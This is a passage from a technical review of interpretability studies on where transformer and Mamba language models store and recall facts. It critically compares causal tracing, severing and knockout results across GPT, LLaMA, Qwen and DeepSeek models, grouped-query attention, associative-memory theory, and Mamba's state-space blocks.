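The attention effect is harder to interpret. The token "le" can receive information about "Space" and "Need" only through attention, and the noise damages all three tokens. Restoring the attention output at "le" therefore brings back clean information about the rest of the name, and the model can then look up the Space Needle wherever it stores the fact. On this reading, early attention assembles the name, and the MLP layers may still supply "Seattle". Meng and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the early attention effects in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, suggesting that a model with fewer layers may have to read the subject's name within one or two of them. But assembling the name can't fully explain the attention effect in Qwen,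 because the effect persisted when Choe and colleagues used single-token subjects.

### Severing and the Gini coefficient

Choe and colleagues then cut either the attention or the MLP layers at the last subject token. Cutting attention in layers 0 to 15 made little difference, though it should have removed much of the effect in Qwen if that effect runs through early attention. When they later extended the test to all layers and all 17 models, cutting early MLP layers caused a large drop in every family, including Qwen.

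To aim the cut at the layers that matter most, they measured how concentrated each module's effect was. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Aᵢ − Aⱼ| / (2L Σᵢ Aᵢ)

Here Aᵢ is the normalized average indirect effect of layer i, and L is the number of layers. The coefficient G is 0 if every layer has the same effect, and approaches 1 in a deep network if a single layer has the entire effect. For a hypothetical four-layer network with effects of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the absolute differences between all ordered pairs add up to 3.2, so G = 3.2 / (2 × 4 × 1) = 0.4.

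In Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model of the same size, the attention effect was highly concentrated around layer 4, counting from 0. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the effects of both modules were more even across the layers. The number of layers doesn't explain this difference, because GPT-J and LLaMA-3.2-3B have 28 layers, the same as Qwen2.5-1.5B, and their effects were also fairly even. The exact position of the peak isn't very reliable, though. Hase and colleagues found that using a ten-layer window made peaks in GPT-J cluster at the same position, which is layer 5 when counting from 1.

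Choe and colleagues mistakenly treat the high concentration as further evidence that attention is important in Qwen. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly an effect is distributed, not how large it is. Multiplying every layer's effect by ten leaves the coefficient unchanged, and a module with a weak effect in a single layer would score higher than one with strong effects in ten layers.

The coefficient was more useful for choosing which layers to sever. This table shows how much of the average indirect effect disappeared when Choe and colleagues severed the layers with the highest concentration:

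| Model | Drop with MLP severed | Drop with attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52% | 31.32% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.40% | 10.82% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 83.55% | 8.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.60% | −0.14% |

Suppose that restoring a state in Qwen2.5-1.5B raises the probability of the right answer by 10 percentage points. About 1.6 points of that rise would remain with the selected MLP layers severed, and about 9.2 points with the selected attention layers severed. The negative figure for the DeepSeek model means severing attention very slightly increased the effect.

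On this test, attention matters most in GPT-2 XL, the model that led to the MLP account, and least in the two models that supposedly rely on attention. This ranking is almost the reverse of what restoration suggests. Even with only 100 prompts, sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between 8.25% and 83.55%.

Choe and colleagues attribute the conflict to how attention works. Attention moves information between tokens in many layers, so information blocked on one route can take another. An MLP layer processes each token separately, so severing it directly interrupts the processing. They conclude that severing fails to suppress attention and therefore underestimates its role.

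Rerouting is a plausible explanation, but GPT-2 XL also has many attention routes and still lost nearly a third of its effect. Rerouting would explain the results only if Qwen were much better at it, and Choe and colleagues give no reason why it should be.

A different explanation, which the paper does not discuss, is that severing can't detect the work that early attention probably does. The restored state at "le" already includes whatever attention collected from "Space" and "Need" in the layers below. In the layers above, those two tokens still carry noise, so attention can collect little clean information from them, and cutting it has little effect. The MLP layers process the clean state at "le" itself, so cutting them has a visible effect. If early attention in Qwen mostly gathers the subject's name, it should score high on restoration and low on severing, as it did. The result with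 one-token subjects suggests that early attention also does something else, but the mismatch between the two tests can be explained without assuming that Qwen has a special ability to reroute information.

### Knockout

Since severing seemed to miss the contribution of attention, Choe and colleagues used a version of Geva and colleagues' knockout test. They zeroed a module's outputs at the last subject token in five consecutive layers at a time, rather than ten, and moved this window up through the network.

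Choe and colleagues tested subject enrichment as Geva and colleagues had, by measuring the percentage of the model's top 50 words for a subject that are related to it, rather than the probability of the right answer. They call this percentage the objects rate. Geva and colleagues had counted only exact matches with words from Wikipedia, but Choe and colleagues also accepted words with a similar meaning, because larger models often express the same thing in different words. They compared words with Sentence-BERT, a model that represents text as vectors, and accepted any pair with a similarity of at least 0.7, where identical words score 1. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary for borderline pairs, as "computer" and "laptop" pass with 0.71 while "movie" and "cinema" fail with 0.68.

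Knocking out early MLP layers substantially reduced the objects rate in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and its DeepSeek counterpart, knocking out early attention layers also reduced it substantially. Five layers are nearly a third of LLaMA-3.2-1B but less than a fifth of Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the difference between these two models is not simply due to removing a larger share of Qwen.

This is the best evidence in the study that Qwen depends on early attention, because the test disrupts the attention layers directly and leaves the rest of the run normal. But the objects rate measures how well the model has developed its representation of the subject, not whether it recalls a particular fact. A model could lose "observation" and "tower" from its top 50 and still correctly give Seattle as the Space Needle's location. The test also can't separate the attention layers' role in reading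 a name from any role in storing facts about it. If information from the rest of "Space Needle" never reaches the token "le", few related words will appear, wherever the model stores its facts.

### Attention more than MLP layers, or as well as them?

Choe and colleagues conclude that in Qwen-based models "Attention modules consistently contribute more to factual inference than MLPs". Their results support the weaker claim that attention modules and MLPs both contribute.

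Rerouting could mean that attention contributes far more than its severing score of 8.25%, but it does not reduce the 83.55% drop from severing MLP layers. Most of the restored effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B still passes through the MLP layers. The two contributions needn't add up to 100%, because the modules work in sequence. If attention has to assemble the name before an MLP layer can use it, losing either one would break the recall.

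The other two tests don't establish that attention matters more, either. In the restoration test, both modules were active across the Qwen family. Discussing the knockouts, Choe and colleagues write only that Qwen stores "a substantial portion" of its factual associations in early attention. Yona and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B depended on a single MLP neuron for facts about Barack Obama, which is further evidence against a minor role for MLP layers in this family.

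Based on the stronger claim, Choe and colleagues recommend that editing methods for Qwen target attention more than MLP layers, but they did not edit any models. Hase and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since tracing did not predict where edits to GPT-J would work best. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also later edited rules successfully in two Qwen models by changing MLP weights. Liu and colleagues drew a more moderate conclusion from their own tracing and developed a method that divides each edit between attention and MLP layers according to the measured effect of each. They report better results than with methods that edit only the MLP layers, though that doesn't show that attention stores the original facts.

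### Exceptions within the families

The contrast between families is clearest in the four models that Choe and colleagues present in their main results. Across all 17, it is less tidy:

| Models | Restoration | Knockout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (5) | Early MLP; in GPT-2 Large, early attention as well | Early MLP in most |
| LLaMA (3) | Early MLP | Early MLP in 1B and 8B; early attention in 3B |
| Qwen2.5 (5) | Early attention and MLP | Early attention in most |
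| DeepSeek, from Qwen (3) | Early attention and MLP | Early attention in 1.5B; inconsistent in 7B; both in 14B |
| DeepSeek, from LLaMA (1) | Early MLP | Early MLP |

GPT-2 Large also shows a strong attention effect, so the effect is not unique to Qwen. Neither the smaller GPT-2 Medium nor the larger GPT-2 XL shows it clearly, so it doesn't simply grow or shrink with model size. The result for GPT-2 Large could be specific to one training run or to the 100 prompts, but there is no way to tell with only one model of each size.

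LLaMA-3.2-3B is a more serious problem because the tests give conflicting results. Restoration shows no clear contribution from attention at the last subject token, but knocking out early attention clearly lowers the objects rate. If the knockout result is right, at least one LLaMA model resembles Qwen, and the two families differ less sharply. If the restoration result is right, a knockout can make attention look important in a model that recalls facts as GPT models do, which weakens the best evidence for the Qwen result.

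DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave inconsistent results in the knockout test, and Choe and colleagues leave that model for future work. In their summary of model designs, they say the 14B model from the same group relies on early attention, although their knockouts implicated both modules.

Early layers at the last subject token were important in all the families. Token position and approximate depth therefore transfer better than module type. However, "early" covers a wide range of layers here, and the last subject token is a likely place for recall in any left-to-right model.

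### The distilled DeepSeek models

DeepSeek-R1 is a large model trained to reason through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek then distilled it by using its output to train smaller models. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company fine-tuned Qwen and LLaMA models on about 800,000 examples, going through the set two or three times. The examples cover mathematics, code, science, logic and more general tasks such as creative writing and answering questions. This training changes a model's weights but not its architecture, so comparing a distilled model with its base can show whether facts are still recalled in the same place after further training.

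Choe and colleagues found that the distilled models generally kept the pattern of their base models. However, only two of the four form a matched pair with a model that they traced:

| Distilled model | Base model | Did Choe and colleagues trace the base? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Yes |
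| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Yes |

The main pattern survived distillation most clearly in the LLaMA pair, where restoration and knockout both point to early MLP layers in both models. It also survived in the Qwen pair, where restoration showed early attention and MLP effects before and after distillation.

DeepSeek trained both distilled models on the same 800,000 examples, yet only one still shows a strong early attention effect. The difference between Qwen and LLaMA must therefore come from something that predates distillation, which could be the models' design or their earlier training. Choe and colleagues found no single design feature that accounts for it.

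We can't learn much about the effect of distillation from the two smaller Qwen distillations, because their base models were versions of Qwen2.5 specialized in mathematics. Severing attention reduces the effect by 8.25% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and not at all in the distilled model of the same size, but the mathematical training could explain this difference as easily as the distillation. The same is true of the inconsistent knockout results in the 7B model. Tracing the two Qwen2.5-Math models would separate the effects of mathematical training from those of distillation.

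## Whether attention design explains the Qwen result

Early attention matters more in Qwen2.5 than in GPT-2, possibly because the two models have different kinds of attention. GPT-2 uses standard multi-head attention, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their weights. Venkatesh (2026) argued in *Architecture, Not Scale* that this sharing concentrates factual recall in very few heads. The paper's experiments show that two Qwen models depend heavily on attention in their first layer, but there are good reasons to doubt that grouped-query attention is the cause or that the facts are stored in that layer.

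### Heads that share keys and values

An attention head computes three vectors for each token, called a query, a key and a value. To update the token "le" in "Space Needle", the head compares the query of "le" with the keys of "le" and all earlier tokens. It turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to add up the tokens' values. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own weight matrices for all three vectors. If Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and dₕ is the length of a key, the output of head i is:

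headᵢ = softmax(Qᵢ Kᵢᵀ / √dₕ) Vᵢ

Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, introduced grouped-query attention, which divides the heads into groups of r. Each head keeps its own queries, but all the heads in group g use the same keys and values:

headᵢ = softmax(Qᵢ K_gᵀ / √dₕ) V_g, where g is i/r rounded down

Each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads but only two key-value heads, so r is 6. Query heads 0 to 5 use key-value head 0, and query heads 6 to 11 use key-value head 1. Suppose head 6 gives a weight of 0.9 to "Space" and 0.1 to "Need", while head 7 does the reverse. Their outputs differ, but both are mixtures of the same two value vectors. If an experimenter sets all the values in key-value head 1 to zero, query heads 6 to 11 all lose their output. In standard multi-head attention, zeroing one head's values affects only that head.

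Sharing is meant to speed up text generation. At every step, a model has to load the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and sharing leaves fewer to load. Ainslie and colleagues converted a large version of Google's T5 model to grouped-query attention, which cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds. The model's average score on their tests barely changed, from 47.2 to 47.1.

### Removing heads from Pythia and Qwen2.5

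Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models. The test used 493 facts with one-token answers, from ten areas including geography, chemistry and mythology. Venkatesh removed attention heads one at a time, starting with the most damaging, and counted how many removals it took for a model to lose 80% of its accuracy. One version of the test used the facts each model knew, and another used only those that all three models in its family knew.

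| Model | Removals, model's own facts | Removals, facts shared within the family |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 1 |

Removing a head in Pythia disables only that head, but removing a key-value head in Qwen also disables the six or seven query heads that use it. This difference can't explain the 50 to 1 gap on shared facts, but it matters for the facts that each model knew individually. On those facts, Pythia-6.9B failed after losing four heads, while the single removal in Qwen2.5-7B disabled seven query heads. Measured in query heads, recall was more concentrated in Pythia-6.9B. Removing the attention heads in layer 16 alone also reduced its accuracy on these facts to zero, so a model with standard attention can have a bottleneck too.

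The shared facts also differ between the families. Pythia-160M recalled only 91 of the 493 facts, which limited the Pythia set to 84, while the Qwen set contains 230. The Pythia results for shared facts therefore come from a small set of easy facts.

Removing all the attention heads in layer 0, the first layer, reduced accuracy by 97.2% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 92.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. The 1.5B model's accuracy fell from 61% to 1.7%. Removing the heads in any one of its other layers did no damage. Venkatesh gives the same two percentages for removing only the most important key-value head in layer 0, so either that head accounts for nearly all the damage or one of the two descriptions is wrong.

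Venkatesh's results for Qwen2.5-0.5B are inconsistent. The table lists one head removed for an 80% loss of accuracy, but the text also gives a figure of eight, with recall centred on layer 4. The higher figure seems more likely. Removing layer 0 reduced this model's accuracy by only 36.4%, and removing layers 0 and 4 together still left an accuracy of 12.7%. If the model started at 54%, as the number of facts it knew implies, that is a loss of about 77%. It's hard to see how removing one head could reduce accuracy by more than that. Either way, the 0.5B model uses grouped-query attention and doesn't have the severe bottleneck in layer 0, so grouped-query attention alone isn't enough to produce one.

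### What the first layer does

Venkatesh also tested the models on sentences like "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to", which should continue with "Mary". The answer is in the prompt, so the task doesn't require recalling a fact. Yet the most important heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B were again in layer 0, and in each model they belonged to the same key-value group as the top head for facts. Removing the top head reduced the margin by which the right name outscored the wrong one by 89.6% in the 7B model and by 175.3% in the 1.5B model, where the wrong name then scored higher.

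If a model needs the same component to recall that Paris is the capital of France and to keep track of Mary and John, the component probably helps it read the prompt. Results on competition mathematics support this. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2025) removed single heads from three Qwen2.5 models. Without head 3 in layer 0, accuracy fell almost to zero.

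*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) reports a similar result in DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models. Disabling one early head reduced accuracy on school-level word problems from 60.4% to 2.6% in the 1.5B model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in the 7B model. Mishra draws no conclusion from this preliminary test, partly because disabling one of three randomly chosen early heads in the 7B model also reduced accuracy by 45 percentage points.

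Both of these studies disabled a single query head and left the shared keys and values alone, so the severe damage didn't depend on disabling a whole group at once, as it might have in Venkatesh's experiment. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that heads in the same group caused similar losses when removed individually from layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, which is some evidence that grouping affects how a model divides up its work. But layer 35 is the model's last layer, and the task was again mathematics.

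Models without grouped-query attention also depend on their first layer. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted individual layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, while deleting any one of the middle layers did little damage. Lad et al. regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, which prepares tokens for the rest of the network.

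Lad and colleagues also describe a feature of Pythia that could explain part of Venkatesh's result. Pythia runs the attention and MLP parts of each layer in parallel, so its first MLP layer receives only the token's embedding. In Qwen, the MLP part runs after attention, and its input includes the attention output. Removing attention from layer 0 therefore changes the input to the first MLP layer in Qwen but not in Pythia. This could make Qwen look much more dependent on early attention even if both families used the same kind of heads. Repeating the test on GPT-2 would help, because GPT-2 has standard attention but runs the two parts in sequence, as Qwen does.

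Pythia and Qwen2.5 also had different training data, tokenizers and training methods, and Venkatesh acknowledges that the study can't fully separate the effects of these differences from those of attention design. The prompts differed too, with Pythia given sentences to complete and Qwen given questions to answer. Because Venkatesh removed only attention heads, the results can't show whether attention matters more than the MLP layers, as Choe and colleagues claimed it does in Qwen.

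Even so, the two studies may have detected the same effect. If Choe and colleagues restored ten layers at a time, the attention peak they found around layer 4 in Qwen2.5-1.5B includes the effect of restoring layer 0. Restoring one layer at a time would show whether layer 0 produces most of that peak.

### LLaMA and the other design factors

The LLaMA models are a better test of grouped-query attention because they also use it. If grouped-query attention made recall depend on early attention, LLaMA should resemble Qwen. Choe and colleagues compared seven of their models on this design feature and several others. The table leaves out the two distilled Qwen models, which have the same values as the Qwen models of the same size.

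| Model | Attention | Heads in all layers | MLP width | Vocabulary (tokens) | Main recall site, according to Choe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Multi-head | 1,200 | 6,400 | 50,257 | Early MLP |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Grouped-query | 512 | 8,192 | 128,256 | Early MLP |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Grouped-query | 1,024 | 14,336 | 128,256 | Early MLP |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Grouped-query | 336 | 8,960 | 151,936 | Early attention |
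| Qwen2.5-14B | Grouped-query | 1,920 | 13,824 | 152,064 | Early attention |

Grouped-query attention doesn't separate the two groups, since both LLaMA models have it and still recall facts mainly through MLP layers. It also doesn't seem necessary for an early attention effect, because GPT-2 Large showed one with standard attention. The number of heads doesn't explain the difference, because the Qwen models have both the lowest and the highest totals, and neither does the width of the MLP layers, because LLaMA-3.1-8B has the widest.

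Vocabulary size separates the models: every Qwen model has more than 150,000 tokens, and every other model has fewer than 130,000. Choe and colleagues discount vocabulary size as the explanation because LLaMA's is close to Qwen's, while its pattern is closer to GPT's. With so few families, vocabulary size may just distinguish Qwen from the rest, as would anything else the Qwen models share, including their training data. Choe and colleagues conclude that the difference probably comes from several design choices interacting with training.

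The comparison doesn't completely rule out a role for grouped-query attention, because it records whether a model shares keys and values but not how many heads share each set. The labels in the last column are also oversimplified, since both modules contributed in Qwen.

A controlled test would need two models that differ only in their attention. The conversion method of Ainslie and colleagues might provide them without training both from scratch. It averages the key matrices and the value matrices within each group of heads, then continues training for about 5% of the original steps. Researchers could trace the same facts before and after the conversion. For a fair comparison, they would also have to give the unconverted model the same extra training.

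### Subjects of a single token

Choe and colleagues tested whether early attention in Qwen does more than combine the tokens of names like "Space Needle". They rewrote prompts into 100 sentences with one-token subjects and repeated the restoration test on four models. The pattern hardly changed, with GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B still showing early MLP effects, and Qwen2.5-1.5B and its distilled counterpart still showing stronger early attention effects than the GPT models.

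This doesn't show that attention stores facts, though. A token can attend to itself, so the attention output at "France" can include a transformed copy of the token's identity. Noise destroys this information, and restoring the clean attention output brings it back. An MLP layer could then use it to look up the capital. A model that relies on attention to pass on a token's identity would therefore show a strong effect from restoring attention output, regardless of where it stores facts.

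In all four models, the effect also increased at the first token after the subject. Choe and colleagues suggest that a one-token subject gives the model too few positions to build up information, so it does some of this at the next word. For such names, even the rule that recall depends on the last subject token may be only approximately true.

### Storing facts in attention or in MLP weights

Attention weights are at least capable of storing facts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved this for a transformer with one layer. Their starting point is the associative memory, a matrix that stores pairs of vectors, much as ROME assumes an MLP matrix does. Give each input x a random vector eₓ of length 1, and each output y a random vector u_y. To store the rule that x leads to f(x), add up one matrix for each pair:

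W = Σₓ u_f(x) eₓᵀ

When we multiply W by the vector for "France", the term for France returns the vector for its stored output, because eₓᵀeₓ = 1. The other terms add a little noise, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If the embeddings have d dimensions, W has d² entries and can store close to d² pairs, apart from logarithmic factors, as long as no two inputs share an output. An MLP layer with m hidden units can store about md pairs.

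Nichani and colleagues then considered a task with S subjects and R relations, and therefore SR facts. Each prompt contains one subject token and one relation token among irrelevant tokens. Each relation has its own set of at most D possible answers, and these sets don't overlap. The transformer has H attention heads of size dₕ, with 4Hddₕ parameters in attention and 2md in the MLP. They proved that it can store all the facts in either of two ways.

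In the attention-only solution, the weights connect "France" with every answer about France, and "capital" with every capital. Attention adds the two sets together, and Paris gets the highest score because it is the only answer in both. This requires d to be at least about the larger of R and D, and Hdₕ to be at least about S + R.

In the MLP solution, attention only finds the two relevant tokens and adds their vectors, and the MLP layer looks up the answer from their sum. Here d can be much smaller, but md must be at least about SR. The MLP layer also needs at least about as many hidden units as there are facts with the same answer, and Hdₕ must still be about S + R.

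With 32 subjects, 32 relations and 8 possible answers per relation, a model has 1,024 facts to store. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the attention-only solution works with d = 32 and Hdₕ = 64, which takes 4 × 64 × 32 = 8,192 attention parameters. With d = 16, the embeddings are too small for that solution, but an MLP layer with 64 hidden units can store the facts. This takes 2 × 64 × 16 = 2,048 MLP parameters, plus 4 × 64 × 16 = 4,096 attention parameters to find the subject and relation. The omitted factors could make the true minimum sizes considerably larger.

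Nichani and colleagues trained small models on a dataset of exactly these dimensions. Models with fewer MLP parameters could compensate with more attention parameters and still reach nearly 100% accuracy, as long as attention was large enough to pick out the relevant tokens. Across a wide range of model shapes, the number of facts stored grew in proportion to total parameter count.

So the transformer design doesn't force facts into the MLP layers, and two models could store the same facts in different places. How far this applies to GPT-2 or Qwen is unclear. The theorems cover one layer, fixed random embeddings, and subjects and relations of one token each. They prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training a large model would produce them. Nichani and colleagues leave open whether larger models store facts this way.

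The theorems also assume that every head has its own keys and values. When six query heads share each set of keys and values, as in Qwen2.5-1.5B, attention parameters fall from 4Hddₕ to about 2.3Hddₕ. If storage capacity grows with the number of parameters, grouped-query attention leaves less room for facts in the attention layers, so the theory gives no reason to expect that it shifts facts into those layers.

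## Mamba, a model without attention or MLP layers

Nichani and colleagues showed that a transformer could store facts in either its attention weights or its MLP weights. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, has no attention or MLP layers, but it also reads text from left to right, predicts the next token and recalls facts. The claim that MLP layers dominate at the early site therefore can't hold in Mamba as it stands, though the claims about token position, depth and the separation of two sites could still hold.

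Sen Sharma and colleagues tested them on Mamba-2.8b and on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of about the same size. Gu and Dao trained Mamba on the same dataset as Pythia and with the same tokenizer, so the two models are a much closer match than Qwen2.5 and GPT-2. However, Mamba-2.8b has 64 layers and Pythia-2.8b has 32.

### Inside a Mamba block

Each layer of Mamba is a single block, and the hidden state grows by the block's output o:

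h(l) = h(l−1) + o

Inside the block, the hidden state of each token takes two paths. The first path carries information between tokens. A matrix W_a turns the hidden state into a vector twice as long, and a convolution mixes this vector with those of the three tokens before it. After a simple nonlinear function, the result c enters a state-space model, which is a running memory of fixed size. For token i, with x as the memory:

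xᵢ = Aᵢ xᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ cᵢ

sᵢ = Cᵢ xᵢ

Here A determines how much of the old memory remains, B how much of the new token enters it, and C what the model reads out. All three depend on the current token, so the model can keep more of its memory at some tokens than at others. If A = 0.9 at every step for one entry of the memory, about 73% of what a token put there remains three tokens later, compared with 0.1% if A = 0.1. Attention can return to any earlier token directly, while Mamba can use only what remains in its memory. This lets Mamba process long texts with less computation.

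The second path is the gate. A matrix W_g and a nonlinear function turn the token's own hidden state into a vector g, without using any other token. The block multiplies s and g entry by entry, and the output projection W_o converts the product back to the size of the hidden state:

o = W_o (s ⊗ g)

The first path does roughly the job of attention. Like an MLP layer, the gate works on one position at a time, and W_o corresponds to an MLP layer's second matrix. But the comparison is loose, because a transformer adds the outputs of its two modules, while Mamba multiplies the outputs of its two paths.

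### Two sites, but no counterpart to the MLP layers

Sen Sharma and colleagues traced 400 facts from six relations, including capital cities, occupations and company headquarters. They corrupted the input by replacing the subject. For example, replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé changed the answer from basketball to soccer.

Restoring Mamba's hidden states had a strong effect at the same two sites as in the GPT studies, the last subject token in early-to-middle layers and the last prompt token in later layers. The late site was to be expected, as in GPT, but Mamba's design does not guarantee the early one.

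Sen Sharma and colleagues then restored s, g and o separately, in windows of ten layers. The state-space output s had a high indirect effect only at the late site, much like attention in GPT models. The block output o had strong effects at both sites. In Pythia, a transformer, MLP outputs had an effect only at the early site. Mamba's gate g came closest to this pattern, with more effect at the early site than at the late one, but its effects were very weak. The researchers concluded that no state in Mamba specializes in the early site as a transformer's MLP outputs do.

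The strong effect of o at both sites isn't surprising, because o is everything a layer adds to the hidden state. Its transformer equivalent is the sum of the attention and MLP outputs, which would presumably also matter at both sites.

The weak effect of restoring g is harder to interpret, because restoring one factor of a product may not bring the product closer to its clean value. Suppose one entry of s is 2 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, and the matching entry of g is 3 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run. The clean product is 6 and the corrupted product is −1. Restoring g alone gives −3, which is further from 6 than −1 is. The gate could therefore be essential at the early site even if restoring it alone has little effect.

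In an appendix, Sen Sharma and colleagues subtracted the effects of s and g from the effect of o. The effect at the late site cancelled out, but a clear effect remained at the early site, which they took as confirmation that W_o mediates recall there. But W_o is the same matrix in the clean and corrupted runs, so the remainder could be the part of the effect that depends on s and g together. The result still places recall in the blocks at the early site, but it doesn't single out one set of weights within them.

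### Severing the paths

Sen Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern when they severed s, g or o at the last subject token. For restored states below about layer 27, severing any of the three clearly reduced the effect. Severing o reduced it the most, partly because doing so also cuts off s and g, and severing g reduced it more than severing s. In GPT-2 XL, severing the MLP layers had reduced the effect far more than severing attention, but Mamba shows no such clear division between its paths.

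The division between layers was sharper in Mamba than in Pythia. Restoring states at the last subject token had a strong effect up to layer 46 and almost none above it, while the normalized effect at the last prompt token jumped to 1 above that layer. The information needed for the answer evidently leaves the subject at about this depth. Severing s or o at the last prompt token considerably reduced the effect of states in layers 47 to 50, which suggests the state-space path is still supplying information there.

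Layer 46 is 72% of the way up Mamba. In GPT-2 XL, attention at the end of the prompt had its strongest effect around layer 32 of 48, or 67% of the way up. The experiments used different kinds of damage and different measurements, so the closeness of the two figures is only suggestive. The exact boundary may also depend on the six relations tested, since the site in transformers moves considerably with the type of prompt.

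### Editing three matrices

ROME needs a matrix it can treat as a key-value memory, and a Mamba block has three candidates. Sen Sharma and colleagues applied ROME to each of them, layer by layer, using the first 2,000 cases in COUNTERFACT. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of efficacy (how often the new answer is more probable than the old one), generalization to reworded prompts, and specificity (how often similar subjects keep their own answers). One low rate lowers a harmonic mean more than an ordinary average. For example, rates of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.50 would give a harmonic mean of 0.74 and an ordinary average of 0.81.

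Editing any of the three matrices produced high scores over a range of early and middle layers, but each had its own pattern:

| Matrix | What it feeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| W_a | The path between tokens | Poor generalization in early layers |
| W_g | The gate | Sudden drops at some middle layers; generalization falls after about layer 43 |
| W_o | The hidden state directly | Best overall; generalization falls after about layer 43 |

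Editing any of the three matrices can insert a new fact, much as Hase and colleagues found for many layers of GPT-J, so the success of edits to W_o does not prove that Mamba stores facts there. W_o also has a practical advantage, because its output reaches the hidden state without further changes inside the block, whereas the effect of an edit to W_a must first pass through the convolution, the memory and the gate.

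The drop after layer 43 is more informative. If the later tokens already hold the information they need from the subject by about layer 46, editing the subject's representation in a later layer has little chance of changing the answer. Tracing can therefore indicate the layer after which edits should stop working, even if it can't identify the best earlier layer to edit.

### Relations as linear functions

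Sen Sharma and colleagues also compared how the two models get from an enriched subject to an answer. For some relations in transformers, earlier research had found that a single linear function could replace this whole computation. With **s** as the hidden state of the subject, the approximation is:

F(**s**, r) ≈ βJ**s** + b

The matrix J describes how the model's output state changes when each entry of the subject's state changes slightly. The researchers averaged J and the constant b over five examples of a relation, such as five countries and their capitals. They used a search to choose the scaling factor β, the rank of J and the layer. They measured faithfulness, the share of the relation's facts that the linear function retrieves correctly.

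Faithfulness exceeded 50%, a coarse cut-off, for 10 of 26 factual relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia. In both models, the method did badly on relations with many possible answers. Neither model seems to use one simple readout for all its facts.

### Blocking information between tokens

The knockout test of Geva and colleagues was the hardest to adapt. In a transformer, an experimenter can stop "of" from attending to "le" by setting one attention weight to zero. Mamba has no such weight, although the state-space part is linear, so one can calculate exactly what token q retains from the convolved vector of an earlier token k:

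contribution = C_q (A_q A_(q−1) ⋯ A_(k+1)) B_k c_k

Subtracting this term doesn't fully remove token k from the memory, because the convolution has already mixed token k into the vectors of the next three tokens. Those vectors also add information about token k to the memory, and the nonlinear function after the convolution makes that information difficult to isolate. When Sen Sharma and colleagues subtracted only this term, Mamba could often still use information from token k.

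They used a less precise method instead, replacing the input to a token's convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, which blocks that token's information from reaching any later token. On 700 facts, with ten layers blocked at a time, blocking the words outside the subject in early-to-middle layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 50%. Blocking the subject lowered the probability in early layers, where Mamba presumably combines the tokens of a name, and again in layers 43 to 48, which match the boundary found by severing. Blocking only the last subject token lowered it most around layers 20 and 21.

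This is broadly the sequence that Geva and colleagues described in GPT models. But the method can't establish that the subject's information travels directly to the end of the prompt, because it also keeps that information from every token in between.

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, disputed that finer blocking was impractical. They wrote the state-space operation as a table with one entry for each pair of tokens and set the chosen entries to zero. They tested versions of Mamba, its successor Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and GPT-2 on 672 facts that all the models answered correctly, blocking nine layers at a time. Every model's performance dropped markedly when they blocked information from the subject to the last token in the middle-to-late layers. Both kinds of architecture thus transfer information directly from subject to answer,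 and five LLaMA 3 and Mistral models did so too.

Endy and colleagues also found that the memory features that decay most slowly carry most of this information. Blocking only the slowest third had nearly the same effect as blocking all the features, while blocking the fastest third did almost nothing. This makes sense, since the subject's information has to last for several words before the model uses it.

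Endy and colleagues found that GPT-2 depended on the relation words in very early layers, while the Mamba models depended on them mainly in later ones. Sen Sharma and colleagues saw damage from blocking non-subject words in Mamba's early-to-middle layers, but they blocked the route to every later token, whereas Endy and colleagues blocked only the route to the last one. Mamba may combine the relation words with one another first and pass the result to the last token later, which would explain both findings.

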